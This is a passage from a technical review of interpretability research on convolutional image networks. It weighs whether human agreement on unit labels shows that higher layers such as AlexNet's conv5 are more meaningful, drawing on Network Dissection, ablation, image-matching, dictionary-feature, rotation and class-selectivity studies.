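In the study by Colin and colleagues, models scored descriptions of features, but measuring agreement still required several people to write the descriptions. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had almost the same plausibility score, so that score alone would not have shown that people agreed less about DINOv2's features.

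*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) comes closer to predicting why people disagree. It separately measures how clear the common theme in a unit's images is and whether the images contain several distinct themes, then compares both measures with people's perceptions. A unit with several themes should get different labels from different people, but the measures would not detect disagreement over what to call a single clear pattern.

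### Where people are still the reference

People are still needed to judge labels for concepts that a model can't recognise. In one simulation, *Beyond Top Activations* gave each of 2,048 ResNet-50 units the best-fitting ImageNet class or category and measured how well SigLIP detected that concept. SigLIP was nearly perfect for 1,059 units, but for 217, about one in ten, it did little better than guessing, or worse. A SigLIP-based score for one of those 217 units would be almost meaningless, even though SigLIP ranks whole methods well. The simulation used only ImageNet concepts, and SigLIP may do worse on the fine textures and line patterns that lower layers detect. Checking this would require human labels for those patterns and textures.

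Language models have a related limit. *AutoPsych*, which proposes another automated version of these human experiments, points out that methods based on language models work only for concepts that text can describe. If a unit responds to a clear pattern with no common name, a language model may give it a low score even though people would recognise the pattern at once. An image-similarity score could find such a unit, but people would still have to judge whether a proposed name fits it.

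Models can reasonably be used to screen thousands of units and compare labelling methods, provided that the model judging the labels isn't closely related to the one that wrote them. People should then check a random sample that includes units the model rated poorly, as well as any individual label that matters to a conclusion. They need to repeat the check for each new kind of layer or concept, because a model whose judgements match people's on ImageNet objects at the end of a ResNet-50 may not match them on the stripes and colours of AlexNet's conv1.

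## Does high agreement at higher layers show that those layers are more meaningful?

Human consistency in the 2017 vote was highest at conv5. This shows that conv5 is the most meaningful of AlexNet's five convolutional layers only if three assumptions hold. The first is that when people agree on a unit's label, the unit has a clear meaning to them. The second is that this meaning describes something the network uses. The third is that a layer with more such units is more meaningful.

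"Meaningful" can have three different senses in this argument. A unit is meaningful to people if they can see what its images have in common. It is useful for the task if its activation carries information about the correct answer. It is causally important if the network's answers get worse when someone silences it. A unit that detected watermarks would be clear to people but of little use for recognising kitchens. Two units that both detected beds would be clear and useful, but silencing one might change nothing, because the network could rely on the other.

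### The case for the inference

Network Dissection labels units without human votes, and it finds more objects in higher layers. Zhou and colleagues applied it to several layers of AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. In all four networks, the higher layers had more object and scene detectors. Bau and colleagues (2020) give exact counts for VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers lower matched 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours.

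The pattern is consistent enough to rule out a quirk of the 2017 annotators. But the number of different concepts a layer detects is an unfair way to compare layers, because Broden has over a thousand objects and scenes, while a layer devoted entirely to colours and textures could score at most 58, even if every unit matched its concept perfectly. Zhou and colleagues also divide each count by the number of units in the layer, but this doesn't remove the limit.

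A layer's height in the network isn't enough to produce object detectors either. Zhou and colleagues dissected conv5 in networks that had learned without human labels, for example by reassembling scrambled pictures or predicting the colours of grey ones. Nearly all of these networks had AlexNet's design, but their conv5 layers had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. In a GAN that generates pictures of kitchens, Bau and colleagues found the most object and part detectors in the middle of the network, not near the output. A GAN outputs a picture, whereas a scene classifier outputs a category that people chose and named. The top layers of a classifier probably match our words for objects so well because objects help tell those categories apart.

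### Removing units

The assumption that labels describe something the network uses has better support. In their 2020 experiment on VGG-16, Bau and colleagues silenced more than the four units that mattered most for ski resorts. They ranked all 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much the loss of each one harmed recognition of ski resorts in the training images. They then removed larger sets, without retraining the network, and tested it on separate images:

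| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (guessing = 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (guessing = 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 of the network's 512 units left it barely able to recognise a ski resort. When the other 492 were removed instead, it recognised ski resorts nearly as well as before but could recognise almost nothing else. Other scenes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.6 points.

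Overall accuracy fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%, but an average over all classes can hide severe damage to one of them. Each scene accounts for 1/365 of the overall figure, so losing ski resorts completely would lower it by at most 0.27 points. The actual fall was 0.7 points, so the removal must also have lowered accuracy on other scenes.

Bau and colleagues then counted the scenes for which each unit was among the four most important. Units that were important to more scenes had a higher IoU with their concept. This is the most direct evidence that the network relies on units that people can name. It makes sense, because a tree detector can help with forests, parks and ski resorts.

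The link between a unit's IoU and its importance could come partly from the concepts themselves. Trees, for example, appear in many scenes, so a tree detector is useful for many classes. They are also large enough for a blurry activation map to match well. A unit for a small, rare object might be just as clear to people but have a lower IoU and matter to fewer scenes. The experiment also covered only one layer, so it supports the labels of some units in that layer but doesn't show that higher layers matter more than lower ones.

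### Matching pictures without naming them

If higher layers are clearer to people, this should also show up in tasks that don't require words. In one such task, image matching, people see some images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced the task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to compare photographs with artificial images as explanations of GoogLeNet's units.

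In the first experiment, ten people who knew about such networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as examples, 82% with artificial images, and close to half the time with no examples. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and laypeople.

Accuracy was fairly high in most layers. People could match the stripes, colours and textures of the lower layers as well as the object parts of the higher ones, so they may be able to see low-level patterns that they find hard to name. However, 45 units is only five for each of the nine blocks of layers, and scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences between layers.

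The results for individual units give Bau and colleagues some support. Borowski and colleagues noticed that the easy units tended to show clear object parts or shapes, while the hard ones had varied images or patterns that matched no human concept. They were also often surprised when people chose correctly, so a correct choice does not prove that someone could say what a unit responds to.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* used the same task on nine networks. The researchers averaged the unit scores in each layer and calculated the rank correlation between these averages and the layers' positions in the network. For most networks, they found no substantial correlation.

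The exceptions were the two networks trained as part of CLIP, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, where higher layers were clearly easier. The same two designs trained only on ImageNet showed much weaker trends. The researchers suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers clearer and earlier ones less clear. So agreement may rise with height in some networks, but this seems to depend on training and is not a general property of higher layers.

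The study found no trend in the other networks, but it could have missed a modest one. The researchers sampled about 84 units per network. A later study reused 80 of the ResNet-50 units, which came from 43 layers, or about two per layer. A correlation across 43 layers must exceed about 0.30 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers also skipped the very first convolutional layers, whose filters one can inspect directly. These correspond to AlexNet's conv1, where the automatic labels did worst in the 2017 vote.

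### Harder images and shortcuts

The scores also depend on how extreme the images are. In the standard task, the two new images come from the very ends of the unit's range. *Scale Alone* also tested two of the networks with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile. An image at that percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of images do, but accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and nearly to chance when they were artificial images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

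Units that were easy to predict with extreme images were not necessarily easy to predict with slightly weaker ones. This undermines the inference that a unit is meaningful because annotators agree about its top images, since those annotators may not be able to predict its response to weaker images. The researchers considered whether the weaker images might belong to a separate kind of behaviour, which would have made the harder test unfair. They found no sign of this, since the activations fell smoothly from a single peak.

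People can also choose correctly without understanding the unit. In the 2026 control by Colin and colleagues, people shown uninformative strong examples still chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials and 53.6% of 1,840 trials, and neither result is likely to be due to chance.

The shortcut of ruling out the image that resembles the weak examples could affect some layers more than others. Suppose a unit responds to fish scales. Its strong examples will be fish, and its weak examples may be dogs. People can then pick the new picture of a fish without noticing the scales. Units tied to one category are more common in higher layers, so the task may overstate how clear those layers are. The 2026 control compared whole networks, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

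### Units and mixtures of units

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tried to block the shortcut by drawing the weak examples from the same ImageNet categories as the strong ones. For the fish-scale unit, people would compare fish that activate it with fish that don't. They looked through some trials afterwards and judged that the change had only partly worked.

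They also asked whether single units are the right thing to show people. A network may represent more patterns than it has units by spreading each pattern over many units, an idea called superposition. *Choosing the right basis* therefore compared units with dictionary features, which are fixed mixtures of units. For each unit, the researchers took its 300 top images and collected the whole layer's activations on them in a table $A$. They then looked for two smaller tables, with no negative numbers, whose product comes close to the original:

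$$A \approx ZD^{\top}$$

Each column of $D$ is a mixture that gives a weight to every unit in the layer. $Z$ records how strongly each mixture is present in each image. The method found ten mixtures for each unit, and the researchers kept the one that was most often the strongest. This mixture, the unit's matching feature, was therefore active on many of the same images as the unit. The network's decisions were at least as sensitive to the features as to the units.

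The table shows the results with the controlled examples. "Correlation with depth" is the correlation between people's accuracy on a unit or feature and the height of its layer.

| Network | What people judged | Correct choices | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Units | 76.2% | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50 | Dictionary features | 85.1% | 0.35 |
| VGG-16 | Units | 77.1% | 0.24 |
| VGG-16 | Dictionary features | 81.5% | 0.38 |

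In both networks, features in higher layers were easier for people. For units, which are what the 2017 annotators judged, this correlation was not significant in either network after correction for multiple comparisons. The study therefore suggests that higher layers contain clearer patterns, but looking at single units partly hides them.

Even for features, depth accounts for only 12% to 14% of the variation in accuracy (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38). The study's claim that the advantage of features grows with depth is also less certain than it appears, because a significant correlation and a nonsignificant one may not differ reliably from each other. If we treat the two sets as independent, the difference between 0.35 and 0.09 has a p-value of about 0.09, and the difference between 0.38 and 0.24 has a p-value of about 0.34.

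The choice between units and features changed which network looked clearer. With dictionary features, people did better on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, but with units there was no detectable difference. To find out why, the researchers measured how far each feature $d$ spreads over the $p$ units of its layer:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d\rVert_1 / \lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

Here $\lVert d\rVert_1$ is the sum of the feature's weights and $\lVert d\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 for a feature made of a single unit and 0 for one spread evenly over the whole layer. The average score was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. In a layer of 256 units, a feature spread evenly over 100 of them would score 0.40, and one spread over about 86 would score 0.45. The difference between the networks is small, and in both a typical feature involves many units.

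*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) also reports evidence consistent with superposition in image models and the visual cortex. If superposition is stronger in some layers than in others, comparing layers by single units could be as misleading as the comparison of these two networks.

### Rotating conv5

However, single units are not arbitrary, as Bau and colleagues showed in 2017 by rotating the activations of conv5 in the scene-trained AlexNet. At each position in the image, conv5 produces 256 numbers, one per unit. A rotation replaces them with 256 new numbers, each a weighted sum of all the old ones, and can be exactly undone.

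Suppose a layer has only two units, one for dogs and one for cars. Rotating by 45 degrees gives two new units:

$$u = \frac{\text{dog} + \text{car}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{\text{dog} - \text{car}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A dog that activated the old dog unit at 10 now gives 7.1 on both new units. A car that activated the car unit at 10 gives 7.1 on $u$ and −7.1 on $v$. Looking at $u$ alone, we can't tell dogs from cars. But adding $u$ and $v$ and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives back the old dog unit, so the layer has lost no information.

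A full random rotation reduced the number of unique detectors in conv5 by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of unique detectors fell in both.

The count fell, but it would have stayed about the same if concepts appeared in most directions. Training must therefore have aligned some of the units with concepts that people have named. This supports labelling units and contradicts an earlier finding, which Bau and colleagues quote, that single high-level units are no easier to interpret than random mixtures of them.

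But the rotated layer is exactly as useful as the original, because the rest of the network can undo the rotation and give the same answers as before. To test whether a network could also learn to use the rotated activations directly, Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet that was 50.3% accurate on 365 kinds of scene, froze its convolutional layers and retrained the layers above from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. A layer can therefore lose four fifths of its detectors without becoming noticeably less useful, so the number of nameable units can't be a measure of how useful a layer is.

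Something similar can happen during ordinary training. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's activations, greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation helps the network rotate its activations as it learns.

Some of the rotated directions still looked convincing. The top images for one of them consistently showed heads, although its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original unit for heads. An annotator who saw only those images would probably have accepted "head" as a label for a random mixture of units. Neither paper reports a human vote on rotated directions. Such a vote would give a baseline for the 91% at conv5 by measuring how often people accept labels for random mixtures of units.

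The original units can still be important despite the rotation result, because the layers above conv5 were trained to use them. Silencing one can therefore harm the network's performance, as it did in VGG-16.

### Do networks need selective units?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units that look most meaningful are the ones a network depends on. They scored each unit's class selectivity from 0, for a unit with the same average activation on every class, to 1, for a unit active for only one class. They then silenced units one at a time.

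A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. There was also no sign that selective units mattered more in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

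Removing a unit from a finished network has limits as a test. If several units do the same job, removing one will have little effect even though the job is essential. It also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They added a term to the quantity that the network tries to minimise:

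$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity of the network's units. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a penalty that cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. When selectivity was cut to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about two points of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the usual level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, and the strongest reward lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy to about 25%.

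The penalty could have moved selectivity from individual units into mixtures of units, as a rotation would. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures. The selectivity of these mixtures had also fallen, so the penalty had not simply moved it, but in the last two convolutional layers the mixtures' selectivity hardly changed. Layers close to the output may have to keep the classes easy to separate, however selective their individual units are.

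### Replies to the evidence against selective units

Other studies found a larger role for selective units. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos cite Amjad and colleagues (2018), who got the same result for removing single units but found that selectivity appeared helpful when they removed many units together. Leavitt and Morcos call that benefit mild. A 2018 follow-up by Zhou and colleagues found that removing class-selective units harmed particular classes, though not always the class that the unit favoured, and that gains on other classes could leave overall accuracy unchanged. Overall accuracy can therefore hide damage to particular classes, as the ski resort experiment also shows.

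*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) concludes that class selectivity is important for learning in the first rounds of training, a period that Leavitt and Morcos had barely examined. A class-selective unit could therefore help a network learn even if the trained network does not need it.

The most important reply is that class selectivity does not measure how clear a unit's concept is. In a network that sorts scenes into 365 classes, a unit that detects trees perfectly might have an average activation of 5 on each of the 100 classes that contain trees and 0 on the rest. Its highest class average is then 5 and its average over the other 364 classes is about 1.36, so its selectivity is (5 − 1.36)/(5 + 1.36), or 0.57. A unit active only for ski resorts would score 1, even if nobody could say what in those pictures it responds to. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge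 that they did not measure selectivity for features such as trees, so their result may not apply to units that detect such features.

This removes much of the apparent conflict with the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues. In that study, the units that mattered to many scenes matched concepts well, but a unit that matters to many classes will often have low class selectivity. Class-selective units could therefore be dispensable even if concept detectors are important. To test this properly, researchers would need to remove units whose human labels passed a vote and units in the same layer whose labels failed, then compare the damage class by class.

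Low-level selectivity can matter as well. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita, in which removing units that respond to edges at a particular angle did more harm than removing units with weaker preferences. The network would depend on such a unit even if people never agreed on a label for it.

### From units to layers

Even if some labelled units are important, a layer with more of them isn't necessarily more meaningful. Zhou and colleagues built a version of AlexNet with 768 units in conv5 instead of 256 and no fully connected layers. It had many more unique detectors, but its accuracy on scenes was within about half a point of the original's.

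They also found that networks with more object detectors in their last convolutional layer tended to do better when a simple classifier used that layer for new tasks. This supports a link between how many nameable units a layer has and how useful it is. But in the original 2017 comparison, the networks fell into two groups, those trained with human labels and those trained without, and much of the correlation could come from the difference between the groups. Morcos and colleagues add that larger networks have more units, so they would have more detectors even if the share of units that match a concept stayed the same.

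If "meaningful" means causally important, some evidence suggests that higher layers are less meaningful. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity rose with depth, but in all three of their networks, removing units from early layers did more damage than removing them from later ones. Differences in layer size make this comparison unfair, though. Their CIFAR-10 network had 64 units in its lowest layer and 512 in its highest, so removing one unit took away a much larger share of the lowest layer.

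In a network like AlexNet, conv5 receives the photograph only through the four layers below it, so any information it carries about the scene must already be present in the output of conv1, in a form that is harder to read. Higher layers are more useful for the task in the sense that a simple classifier can more easily read off the correct class from them, as Alain and Bengio found in work that Morcos and colleagues cite.

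Human agreement on unit labels doesn't measure how well a classifier can predict the class from a layer. Rotating a layer's activations removes most of the nameable units, but a simple classifier can predict the class just as well afterwards, because it uses weighted sums of the activations and can undo the rotation. In scene classifiers like AlexNet, layers closer to the output have more units with familiar names and also make the class easier to predict, but a layer can make the class easy to predict without having many such units.
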